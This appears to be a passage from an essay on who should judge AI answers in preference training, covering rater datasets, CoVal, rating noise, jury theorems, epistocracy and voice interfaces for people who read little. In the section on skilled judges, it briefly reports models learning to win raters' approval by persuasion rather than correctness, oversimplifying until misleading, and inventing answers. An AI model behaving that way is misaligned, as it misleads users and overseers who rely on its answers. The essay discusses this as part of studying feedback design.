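The choice of dataset also matters because different groups prefer different answers. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured slang and jokes, while raters in PRISM and in an early Anthropic dataset marked them down. Anthropic's raters also preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests, unlike the voters on LMArena. A developer who mixes these datasets decides how much each group's preferences count, even if nobody thinks of the proportions as a decision about values. Raters' preferences can also differ from what people might expect. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options were 34 points less likely to win.

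The fourth premise is partly false, because developers can and do override raters on safety and on subjects covered by a rulebook. The conclusion may still hold, though, because the people who write rulebooks and set hiring tests are very unlikely to have less schooling than the raters. If graduates' values differ from other people's, a model could learn them from the company's staff instead of from its contractors.

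### What CoVal kept and what it dropped

A preference shows which answer a person chose but not why. In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record the reasons as well. They worked with the same group of roughly 1,000 people that OpenAI had asked about its models' behaviour. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 requests on contentious subjects. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own.

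The researchers used language models to remove comments that weren't criteria, such as "I like this", and others that contradicted themselves, had little to do with the request or were too unclear to use. One unclear comment read "No resignation form updated,". Its writer probably wanted something specific, and the researchers would have counted the same wish if it had been written clearly.

Hitzig and colleagues' filter kept criteria with bad grammar as long as the meaning was clear, and about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained. Still, people who struggle to write, or who are writing in their third language, are more likely to write something unclear. Adding criteria was also optional, which favors people who find writing easy. Hitzig and colleagues don't report the education or first language of the people whose comments they removed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

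The surviving criteria form a collection called CoVal-full, with about 15 for each request. A shorter version, CoVal-core, usually keeps four. The researchers made it by using a language model, with human review, to merge repeated criteria and pick those with the highest average ratings that didn't conflict. The shorter rubric is much more usable, but averages favour what most people mildly approve of. If three people in ten give a criterion the maximum of 10 and the other seven give it 0, its average is 3, so it ranks below a criterion that everyone rates at 4.

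One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion in CoVal-full was to include relevant Islamic context, and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. Neither was kept in CoVal-core, where the criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. An answer would therefore earn nothing for explaining the religious background. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

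CoVal-full has a milder tilt, since its scoring favors criteria that more people rated. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the author rated a criterion that a participant had written, so a rating of 8 contributes 8 × 1 = 8. A criterion supplied by the researchers that 16 people rated at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. The researchers' criteria can therefore outweigh something that a participant cared about more, although it is reasonable to trust 16 ratings more than one.

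The researchers tested both versions on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. Both versions were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, with CoVal-full ordering 75% of pairs correctly and CoVal-core 76%. By this measure, dropping most of the criteria did not reduce accuracy. But the measure averages the crowd's opinions, so it would barely reflect a loss to people whose criteria were dropped.

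OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and says the criteria are the participants' views, not its own. So even a developer that asks people for their reasons still decides which reasons to act on. CoVal makes this easier to see than a reward model would, because anyone can compare the two versions and see that the Islamic context is gone.

### When a recorded preference isn't one

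Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that many of these judgments don't express values at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. In PRISM, they found that one person who saw the same exchange three times, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help, scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

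The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to an identical answer. In 25, they judged that the content gave no basis for a real preference. In 14 more, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what they noticed. One participant gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed fair one time and evasive the other. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

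A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how consistently each person rates. 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, and a few requests had near-duplicates with the same meaning. The same person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale in 71% of cases, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Most people were fairly consistent, but there were enough exceptions to matter when only a few raters judge each item.

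Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They also found that more consistent raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average. If this is right, ordinary noise skews the result, making the raters as a whole look more permissive than the most consistent of them are.

The finding is weaker than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues say they removed the most inconsistent raters, but their appendix shows that the filter divides raters at the midpoint and discards half of them. The verdicts also come from samples of only five raters, so the result for a borderline request can easily go either way. Most importantly, the filter measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as self-harm, compared with how much they vary in general, and doesn't use repeated questions. A rater who sees nothing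 wrong with asking about warning signs, but is alarmed by a request for methods, will give widely varying ratings within that theme. The filter may therefore count sensible distinctions as inconsistency, and favour people who rate everything on a sensitive subject as harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether a rater's characteristics predict inconsistency. Among 97 raters, education had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the assumption that people with less schooling supply worse data, although the raters had all chosen to do an online reading task.

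Random answers pull every group's results towards an even split, which makes groups look more alike than they are. If a fifth of all answers were coin tosses, a real gap of 40 points between two groups would appear as 32. So some of the small differences that studies have found between education levels may be larger than they look.

Noise can also cancel out the benefit of a representative pool. In the worked example, suppose a developer recruits the missing group in full, so that it makes up 30% of raters. Its members find the answers hard to read, however, and guess half the time. They would then appear to prefer B only 65% of the time, and A would win with

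(0.70 × 60%) + (0.30 × 35%) = 52.5%.

The raters now match the public, but the result is still the one the public would have rejected. To learn what these people value, the developer would also have to give them answers they can read.

### Keeping disagreement visible

A developer can preserve some of the information that majority votes and averages discard, though doing so has drawbacks. The simplest step is to keep each person's judgment. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing individual ratings, and notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset, which at first gave only the average of five people's scores, now includes the individual scores. An average of 3 out of 5 could mean that everyone found an answer mediocre or that half loved it and half hated it, and a developer needs the separate scores to know which. The paper also suggests letting raters record a tie, since many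 preference tasks make them pick a winner even when they have no preference.

Separate scores are only useful if several people judge the same thing. Community Alignment has 2,582 requests that at least ten people judged, enough to show how opinion divides on each. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 for a human preference, ten judgments of one comparison cost $10 to $100. Most developers would rather spend that money on single judgments of ten different comparisons, for the wider coverage.

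Offering more varied answers is much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, instead of generating four independently. The share of sets that included a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then trained models on each kind of data to favour particular values, using another model to pick the preferred answers. Models trained on the varied answers beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time, while those trained on the ordinary answers barely changed. The method relies on the model that writes the answers to make them diverse, so it may still miss views that are rare in that model's training text.

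Reweighting can correct for an under-represented group without recruiting more raters, but only if the pool already includes some of the group's members. In the worked example, each judgment from the missing group would count ten times (30% divided by 3%), and each of the others about 0.72 times. A's share of the weighted vote would fall to 48%, as in the population. But with 1,000 raters, 30 people would supply 30% of the total weight, and the result would be about as precise as one from 285 equally weighted raters. The correction would also depend on those 30 being typical of the group, which is doubtful if they were the only members able to pass a written test.

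Li and colleagues propose changing the reward model instead. Their method penalizes the model during training when it scores answers that represent one group's perspective differently from those that represent another's. This doesn't require recruiting more people, but somebody has to decide which groups to include and what each group's perspective is. Developers also don't always want equal scores, for instance when one answer contains a factual mistake.

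Checking for noise is affordable, at least for large contracts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice, at least 20 items apart. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Judging whether one person is consistent takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. PRISM's participants had about six conversations each, too few for this check, whereas a professional may rate thousands of answers. A developer who trusts only raters it has checked would therefore favour full-time workers over the occasional contributors who might make the pool more typical. Repeats also can't detect people who understand a question differently from the researchers but answer it consistently.

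Even with perfect data, a model responding to the person who is struggling with a loss must either mention faith or leave it out. One option is to learn what each user likes. Movva and colleagues found that a few examples from each person in Community Alignment were enough to improve predictions of their other choices. Their method lets a developer limit this learning to chosen features, so that a model could learn that someone prefers paragraphs to bullet points without learning to flatter their political opinions. The developer's choice of features is itself a decision about values. Personalisation also depends on the feedback a person gives, so a user who finds the answers too hard to judge would teach the model very little about what they want.

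## Whether AI's judges should be skilled or typical

A developer might hire more knowledgeable raters to reduce mistakes, or raters who resemble the public to bring their values closer to the public's. If the knowledge takes years of schooling, the same people can rarely meet both aims. The choice depends on whether a rater's judgment should be followed because it is likely to be correct or because the rater is entitled to a say.

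### The case for each

The simplest argument for skilled judges is that users suffer when judges make errors. If a rater approves a wrong dose, a patient may be hurt, while the rater loses nothing. Many mistakes can also be spotted only by someone who knows the subject. When judges can't check an answer, a model can win their approval by being persuasive, as happened with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt describe a related risk in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* Raters may prefer short, simple answers to scientific questions, so the model learns to simplify until its answers mislead. It may also learn to invent answers if raters mark it down for saying it doesn't know.

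Typical judges are people who resemble those a system affects. The argument for using them is that users have to live with other people's decisions about tone, caution and what a model will discuss, so they should have a say however well they read. Typical judges may also notice harms that specialists miss. González Barman and colleagues give an example from primatology, where accounts of ape and monkey hierarchies centred on males until more women entered the field. But those women were trained scientists, so the example supports using a wider range of experts more than it supports using untrained judges.

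Expertise also doesn't give one person the right to impose their values on another. A doctor knows better than a patient how likely a treatment is to work, but the patient decides whether two more months of life are worth the side effects.

### When a crowd beats an expert

Supporters of typical judges sometimes add that a large group can be more accurate than an expert. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the standard argument in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct. Each judge has the same chance p of being right, p is above one half, and the judges' mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority of n judges is right, for an odd n, is then

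P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. For three judges who are each right 60% of the time, this gives 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%. As the group grows, the figure rises towards 100%.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
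| 80% of the time | 90% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 35% | 16% |

A majority vote of 15 judges who are each right 60% of the time is almost as accurate as one expert who is right 80% of the time, and a vote of 17 is very slightly more accurate. But experts can vote too. A majority vote of three such experts is right about 90% of the time, and it would take about 40 of the weaker judges to match that. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) makes this point against people who use the Condorcet jury theorem to defend democratic control of AI.

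When judges are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators of one trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time. If they had all been equally accurate and made their errors independently, a majority vote of 15 evaluators would have been right only about a quarter of the time.

Adding judges can lower accuracy even when every judge does better than chance. If two people who are right 60% of the time join three experts who are right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

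Independence is also hard to achieve. Judges who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, language and ways of thinking. Suppose 15 raters are right 70% of the time on three-quarters of answers. The other quarter contain a convincing falsehood, and on those they are right only 30% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only

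(0.75 × 95%) + (0.25 × 5%) = 72.5%

of the time, down from 79%. Hiring a thousand such raters would hardly help. The majority would get nearly all the ordinary answers right and nearly all the convincing falsehoods wrong, so its accuracy would never exceed 75%. The lone expert at 80% would beat a crowd of any size.

This is a reason to want variety among raters even on factual questions. A nurse and a carer may be fooled by different things, so they are less likely to make the same errors. Fifteen graduates who trust the same confident style will tend to make the same errors, so their combined judgment is closer to that of one rater than to that of fifteen independent raters.

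The theorem doesn't apply when there is no correct answer, because then nobody can be right 60% of the time. The arithmetic still works, but it gives the chance that the majority's preference wins, not the chance that the crowd finds the truth. If 60% of people prefer a warm reply to a brisk one, a vote among 101 typical raters will choose the warm reply 98% of the time, so the preference of the other 40% almost never wins. Steingrüber and Baum also see a tension in using the theorem to defend democratic methods. Many people favour those methods because they doubt that moral questions have a single correct answer, but the theorem assumes one.

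### The dispute over rule by the knowledgeable

Philosophers since Plato have argued about a similar choice in politics. They call rule by the knowledgeable epistocracy. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends a moderate form of it, in which people would have to show some political competence, perhaps by passing an exam, before they could vote.

Brennan begins with three bad juries: one convicts while ignoring the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man for being a Muslim. He argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if most juries do better. He concludes that when a decision can seriously damage people's lives and they are forced to accept it, competent people must make it, and make it competently. He considers elections to be decisions of this kind, so he argues that incompetent voters should not take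 part.

Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) uses the example of thinking that economists should get more votes because they know best. A nutritionist may know exactly what someone should eat and still have no right to force them to eat it.

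Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, challenges John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He argues that political power needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject. Everyone might agree that educating a population helps it govern itself well, but the educated part of an unequal society would not necessarily govern better than the whole, because educated people may share a bias that cancels out the benefit. Matching them to the population by race, class and gender would not rule out such a bias, since it might be one that nobody has thought to measure.

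Estlund imagines taking everyone who can read, drawing a sample from them that matches the population by race, class and gender, and giving its members double votes. He considers this objectionable even though the sample is balanced. Community Alignment's balanced subset of raters is similar, since it includes only people who could read and compare the answers. It is more exclusive in one respect, because everyone else in Estlund's scheme still has a vote.

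Brennan has a good reply, which is that he only needs to claim that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be. He concedes that a voter exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark, but he considers this a smaller injustice than incompetent rule. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he adds that some forms of epistocracy avoid the worry about harm to disadvantaged groups, and that for other forms the worry relies on questionable empirical assumptions.

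Ingham and Wiens give the best answer to Brennan, turning Estlund's suspicion into a general point about selection. A test for one kind of competence will often also select for other traits, some of which make people worse judges. This could easily happen with raters. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT favoured good writers, who may find dense text so easy that they don't notice when an answer is unreadable for others.

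Brennan's principle also applies only partly to AI raters, because it concerns decisions that people are forced to accept, and most chatbot users can stop using the chatbot. But he bases it partly on the idea that nobody should expose others to undue risk. He imagines a doctor who picks a drug because a witch doctor read its name in alphabet soup. The doctor does wrong even if the drug turns out to be the right one. By the same reasoning, a developer shouldn't rely on raters' guesses about doses, even if the guesses turn out to be correct.

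Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, also rejects epistocracy, but on the grounds that the group as a whole usually knows best. She argues that when people solve a problem together, how differently they think matters most, and that the easiest way to get that variety is to include more people. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts a guilty verdict. He couldn't have proved his case alone, but the discussion draws out what the others noticed, and all twelve eventually vote to acquit. Landemore therefore prefers choosing representatives by lottery to picking the best and brightest.

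Her argument relies on a theorem by Hong and Page, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem, once corrected, is trivial. It compares a group containing every available problem-solving algorithm with many identical copies of the best one. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so the mixed group is bound to win. Thompson also reran Hong and Page's computer simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than a typical random group. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) concludes that Landemore's own extension of the theorem, properly applied, would support a version of epistocracy because it depends on ability.

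Varied groups may still be good at solving problems. But even if Landemore is right about juries, her argument does little to support using typical raters the way developers now do. Raters usually work alone, so one in the position of the film's lone doubter would be outvoted without a chance to persuade the others. Landemore says that ability matters as much as diversity when people vote without discussion, and she accepts that a majority will amplify any prejudice most of its members share.

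### Fair procedures and the role of a rater

Several writers have applied these arguments to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) builds on this idea and suggests that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation.

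Steingrüber and Baum explain why a fair process might matter so much. Nobody can justify a developer's rules by showing that they are objectively correct, so supporters of democratic methods want to justify them by giving everyone they affect a say. Steingrüber and Baum think this could work, but only if a model's rules can coerce its users, which is not obvious.

They also point out that training on human feedback doesn't settle who chooses the values, because either experts or the public could decide what the feedback should reward. If a company's staff write the rulebook, the raters who apply it are carrying out the staff's wishes, even if those raters are perfectly representative of the population.

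Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for the developer and judge as it would. It should pick people who agree with it and can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out. If the question is whether a claim is true, it needs people with relevant knowledge. If the question is what a community finds offensive, it needs a representative sample or people who know that community well.
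- **Authority.** Raters decide, somewhat like a small legislature. They have to be a random or representative group, and the developer has to agree to be bound by their decisions.

OpenAI's hiring test for InstructGPT, which favoured people who agreed with its researchers, fits the first role. It would make no sense for the third, where raters are wanted partly because they disagree with the developer. Coyne's condition that the developer must agree to be bound is also demanding. A developer that recruits typical raters but can ignore them gets better evidence about the public without giving the public any power.

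If raters are to have authority, someone has to decide whom they should be typical of. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts with everyone a system will affect, and suggests choosing a representative subset, letting them elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to others. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tries out the first option, using a lottery with demographic quotas instead of the usual ad hoc pool. It acknowledges that quotas are imperfect proxies for values, which is close to Estlund's worry about unmeasured biases.

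### A dose, a condolence and a letter

Landemore recalls the philosopher Protagoras's description of the assembly in ancient Athens, which listened only to experts on how to build a ship but let anyone speak about the public good. A single AI answer can raise both kinds of question, so Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into parts and choosing the judges for each part separately.

Suppose a parent asks an AI model how much fever medicine to give a child, and the model replies with a number of millilitres. The right amount depends on the strength of the syrup, since the same volume of a syrup twice as strong contains twice the drug. A pharmacist will notice that the answer doesn't specify a strength. Most parents won't, and a larger panel of parents would only approve the answer more reliably. Parents all want the safe dose, so their values hardly matter here and skilled judges are clearly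 better. Parents are still useful for checking whether they could measure out the dose from the instructions.

A counsellor judging a reply to someone whose mother has just died can spot a dangerous omission, such as a failure to respond to a hint of suicide. But no qualification settles whether the reply should mention faith, offer practical help or just be brief. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found large differences in how 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Black participants rated the answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did.

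Ali and colleagues also found that models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Another AI model did the scoring, and the researchers had validated it against experts' judgments. The result therefore depends on accepting the experts' idea of emotional awareness, and the groups might disagree about what emotional awareness is.

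The judges of the condolence should therefore be typical of the people who will receive it. They should be bereaved people of different faiths and backgrounds, rather than a random sample of adults asked to imagine a loss. A majority vote among these judges would still be a poor way to choose one tone for everybody.

In the last case, a benefits office uses a chatbot to write letters telling claimants which documents to send and by when. Whether claimants can understand a letter is a factual question, but a welfare lawyer is badly placed to answer it because the lawyer already knows what the letter is supposed to mean. People who read little are the best judges, since they are most likely to get stuck.

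Suppose 30% of claimants read poorly. After reading the letter, 95% of the strong readers can say what they have to do, but only 40% of the weak readers can. Across all claimants, the share who understand it is

(0.70 × 95%) + (0.30 × 40%) = 78.5%.

If the panel were all strong readers, almost everyone would seem to understand the letter. A panel that matched the claimants would include people who misunderstand it, but a majority verdict would hide them because most of the panel would find the letter clear. More than a fifth of claimants could still miss a deadline and lose money. The office therefore needs to look at the weak readers' results separately.

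The office should also test people's understanding instead of asking for their opinion. Someone who has misread the date may sincerely say that the letter was clear. If the office asks "What do you have to send, and by when?", it can compare the reply with the correct answer.

The letter test relies on weak readers without assuming that they are wiser than anyone else. If they read the letter and can't say what is being asked for, it hasn't worked for them, whatever other biases they have. The test is therefore compatible with Estlund's doubt that victims of injustice have special authority about what justice requires. He thinks that whatever gave them their insight may also have damaged their judgment. Brennan could accept the test too, since weak readers are the competent judges of whether the letter works for them.

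The lawyer is still needed to check that the letter is correct. A shorter letter might leave out an exception for self-employed people, and a reader who has never heard of the exception won't notice that it's missing. The weak readers should show whether the letter is clear, and it should have to pass both checks.

### Ordinary judges with expert witnesses

Jury trials have long combined typical decision-makers with skilled advisers. Brennan describes how courts in the United States draw potential jurors at random from the adults of an area and can disqualify individuals for bias or some kinds of incompetence. A court may overturn a verdict if it emerges that the jury reached it corruptly or incompetently. Expert witnesses explain technical matters to the jurors but have no vote.

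A panel judging AI answers could work similarly. For the fever medicine, a pharmacist would explain that the dose is safe for only one strength of syrup. The panel would then decide whether the warning is prominent enough for a tired parent to notice. The pharmacist has no special expertise on that question, and several panel members may well have given medicine to a sick child when they were tired themselves.

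Steingrüber and Baum suggest a different way to combine the two groups. The public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could then add missing ones or veto some. Experts would have the last word, which a jury gives to ordinary people. An expert veto seems right for a drug dose, where a mistake could kill someone, but it would be hard to justify for the tone of a condolence message.

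Jurors also have advantages over raters who work alone for a few minutes. They usually spend days on one case, hear both sides question the experts and discuss the evidence before they vote. Giving raters an expert's note would help, but if the expert is wrong, everyone who relies on the note may be wrong together, and Condorcet's theorem gives no protection against shared errors. Hearing two experts who disagree would at least alert raters to the dispute, though those who can't follow the argument may believe the more confident speaker.

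Jurors need less reading skill than AI raters do, because witnesses give most of their evidence aloud. A person who would struggle with an expert's written report can often follow the same expert answering questions. Even so, US federal law disqualifies jurors who can't read and write English well enough to fill in the juror qualification form.

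## Whether voice interfaces can bring in people who read little

People who read little might judge AI answers by hearing them over the phone and saying what they think, much as a juror can follow an expert's evidence by listening to it. This could work only if software can transcribe their speech accurately, and if the need to read was the main thing keeping them out.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

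In a pilot in rural Maharashtra, India, an automated phone service called FormBharo is enrolling low-income mothers in a health programme. It works by voice because more than half the women in India's poorest fifth of households can't read at all. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) describe the steps in *FormBharo*. When the caller stops speaking, a speech recogniser turns her words into text. A language model picks out the answer, such as her child's date of birth. Fixed rules check it (a phone number must have ten digits, for example) and choose the next question. A second language model words that question, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

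Each step relies on the one before it, so an early mistake can affect later steps. To measure this, Dalmia and colleagues had five Hindi-speaking women record scripted answers, some of them in noisy places or far from the microphone, and combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls. With perfect transcripts, a typical language model filled in about 99% of the form correctly. With transcripts from real speech recognisers, the figure fell to between 86% and 92%, and one model's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points. The scripts left out the hesitations and self-corrections of real callers.

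Lack of privacy is another obstacle. *Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews with 90 people in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa, and found that families and friends often shared phones. A woman may not want to ask about contraception on her brother-in-law's phone, and in a small house others can overhear her. *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* (Medhi Thies, 2015), a review of this research, reports that caregivers of HIV-positive children in Botswana found pressing keys more private than speaking.

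The computing is fairly cheap. In FormBharo, the cheapest language model that met the project's requirements for picking out answers cost about a tenth of a cent per reply. The price of the phone call may matter more to a poor household, unless the service pays for it. Services can also reach more people by offering several ways to connect. According to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), projects most often combine WhatsApp or an app for smartphone owners with a phone line for everyone else.

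### How often the words come out wrong

Researchers measure a speech recogniser's mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

The error rate also counts extra words the recogniser adds, so it can exceed 100%. The table gives the lowest rates from four studies of Indian and African languages, most of them spoken where many adults can't read. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on unscripted phone conversations by more than 36,000 people. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, using models with extra training on such speech. *Nufo* (Keli, Sanogo and colleagues, 2026) pooled existing recordings of Ewe, a West African language. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) used a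 studio recording of the constitution of Mali, where Bambara is spoken.

| Language | Study | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Bhogale and colleagues | 5% |
| Bhojpuri | Bhogale and colleagues | 18% |
| Maithili | Bhogale and colleagues | 25% |
| Oromo | *WaxalNet* | 21% |
| Amharic | *WaxalNet* | 24% |
| Fula | *WaxalNet* | 36% |
| Ewe | Keli and colleagues | 38% |
| Bambara | Diallo and colleagues | 47% |

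If errors were independent, a ten-word sentence would be transcribed correctly about 60% of the time at a word error rate of 5%, and about 6% of the time at 25%. But many errors are harmless. A Bambara recogniser wrote the compound word for "sovereignty" as two words, which counts as two errors although a reader would hardly notice. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports an error rate for Yoruba of 79% when counting words, but only 15% when counting features of the sounds, such as whether a consonant is voiced.

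Other errors change the meaning of what was said. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes recordings from FarmerChat, an AI advice service for small farmers run by the non-profit Digital Green. It reports 335 cases in which the Hindi word for medicine or pesticide became "claim", 194 in which "fertilizer" became "food", and 88 in which "to transplant" became "to stop". If "plant it after rain" becomes "stop it after rain", the advice is lost even though the word error rate is only 25%.

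Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge whether one commercial speech recogniser's transcripts kept the farmer's point. By this measure, the transcripts lost the point in 6% of recordings with little noise and 10% of noisy ones. About a fifth of recordings had more than one speaker, often because a relative or farm adviser was helping with the app. When the researchers isolated the farmer's voice and corrected garbled farming terms, word errors in these recordings fell by 32% to 42% across three commercial recognisers.

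Accuracy also depends on where people live and how they talk. Bhogale and colleagues found that average error rates ranged from about 4% in one Indian district to 44% in another. Error rates were 55% to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a central Indian language, who had moved to Tamil Nadu in the south. Income made little difference, though error rates were slightly higher for richer speakers, perhaps because they mix in more English.

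A speech recogniser doesn't necessarily work well in every language it is listed as supporting. With extra training, the best model in *WaxalNet* got 11% of words wrong in Luganda, which is spoken in Uganda. In *AfriSwitch* (2026), which tests conversations that mix languages, recognisers got an average of 81% of words wrong for Luganda. One of the worst results, 85%, came from a model that nominally supports over 1,600 languages. In *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026), the best open models tested on 39 African languages got about one word in three wrong.

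These rates can improve quickly when someone invests in a language. On one set of recordings in Fongbe, spoken in Benin, the best error rate was 44% in 2016, and *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) reports 9.5% after further training of an existing model. Speech recognition is therefore probably a temporary barrier, at least for languages that attract this kind of work.

### Field trials with people who read little

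Some people can't use a voice system even when its speech recognition is perfect. In Bangalore, Medhi and colleagues asked 58 adults to send 400 rupees to a sibling through one of three versions of a mock banking service. None of the adults could read more than isolated words.

| Version | People who finished | Average time | Average number of prompts from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text menus | 0 of 20 | n/a | n/a |
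| Spoken conversation | 13 of 18 | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Pictures with spoken instructions | 20 of 20 | 13 minutes | 14 |

The times and prompts cover only people who finished. A researcher secretly stood in for the speech recogniser and played recorded replies, so faulty recognition can't have caused the five failures with the spoken version. If the spoken and picture versions had been equally easy, the chance of all five failures occurring in the spoken group would be about 2%.

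The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because people in the picture group first watched a video that acted out how mobile banking works, while the others only heard an explanation. Staff also encouraged anyone who got stuck. Without somebody beside them, many people in the picture group might have given up too, because they were afraid of breaking the phone by pressing a key.

*Avaaj Otalo* (Patel, Chittamuru and colleagues, 2010) describes a longer test of voice, a seven-month study of a phone forum of the same name for farmers in Gujarat. The study began with 51 participants. Callers could record a question, answer someone else's or listen to the list of questions. They left 610 questions, and 77% of the users interviewed said the main attraction was hearing what other farmers had asked.

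The trial provides limited evidence about people who can't read. All the participants were men, because the researchers had trouble finding women farmers with their own phones, and 26 of the 45 whose schooling is known had at least some high school. Of the 63 people who were registered at some point, 18 never called. The ten most frequent callers made over 80% of the calls, so a developer that treated such calls as public opinion would mostly be using the views of those ten men.

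Every user whom Patel and colleagues interviewed preferred pressing keys to speaking commands. That may be weak evidence about speech interfaces today, since the recogniser was trained on American English but used for Gujarati. In *Speech vs. touch-tone*, Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues (2009) found that health workers in Pakistan did better by speaking than by pressing keys, whether or not they read well. But those who read poorly did worse than the others with both methods.

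According to Medhi Thies, the Pakistani workers who read poorly said they preferred the keypad, although they did better on average by speaking. When they couldn't follow the system's language, they stopped talking because they were afraid of showing their confusion in public, and pressing a wrong key was more discreet. A rater with the same fear might pick the first option just to end the call.

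### Why removing the text isn't enough

Menus are hard for many people with little schooling, even when they contain no words. Of the 90 people interviewed for the study by Medhi and colleagues, 56 could not at first use a phone's nested menus, including all 40 who didn't already use a phone. *Some Evidence for Impact of Limited Education on Hierarchical User Interface Navigation*, by Medhi Thies, Lakshmanan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 60 people from poor communities in India took a reading test and then looked for items in a set of 40 pictures. People who read poorly found more than twice as many items, in half the time, when all 40 pictures were on one screen instead of four levels deep in a menu.

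Reading scores and scores on a puzzle test of abstract reasoning both predicted how well people used the menus. This doesn't mean that people who read little are less intelligent. School gives children years of practice at sorting things into categories and following instructions that have no immediate purpose, and people who missed school have often had less practice with computers too. These studies can't separate the effects.

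Adding speech to a picture menu doesn't necessarily help. Medhi Thies describes VideoKheti, an Indian system that let farmers search for videos using speech, touch and pictures. Farmers with about ten years of schooling did much better than those with less than three. Speech helped people pick a crop from a long list, but otherwise it seemed to give them one more thing to think about. Callers to Avaaj Otalo didn't complain about its menus, but the menus were very simple and many callers had been to high school.

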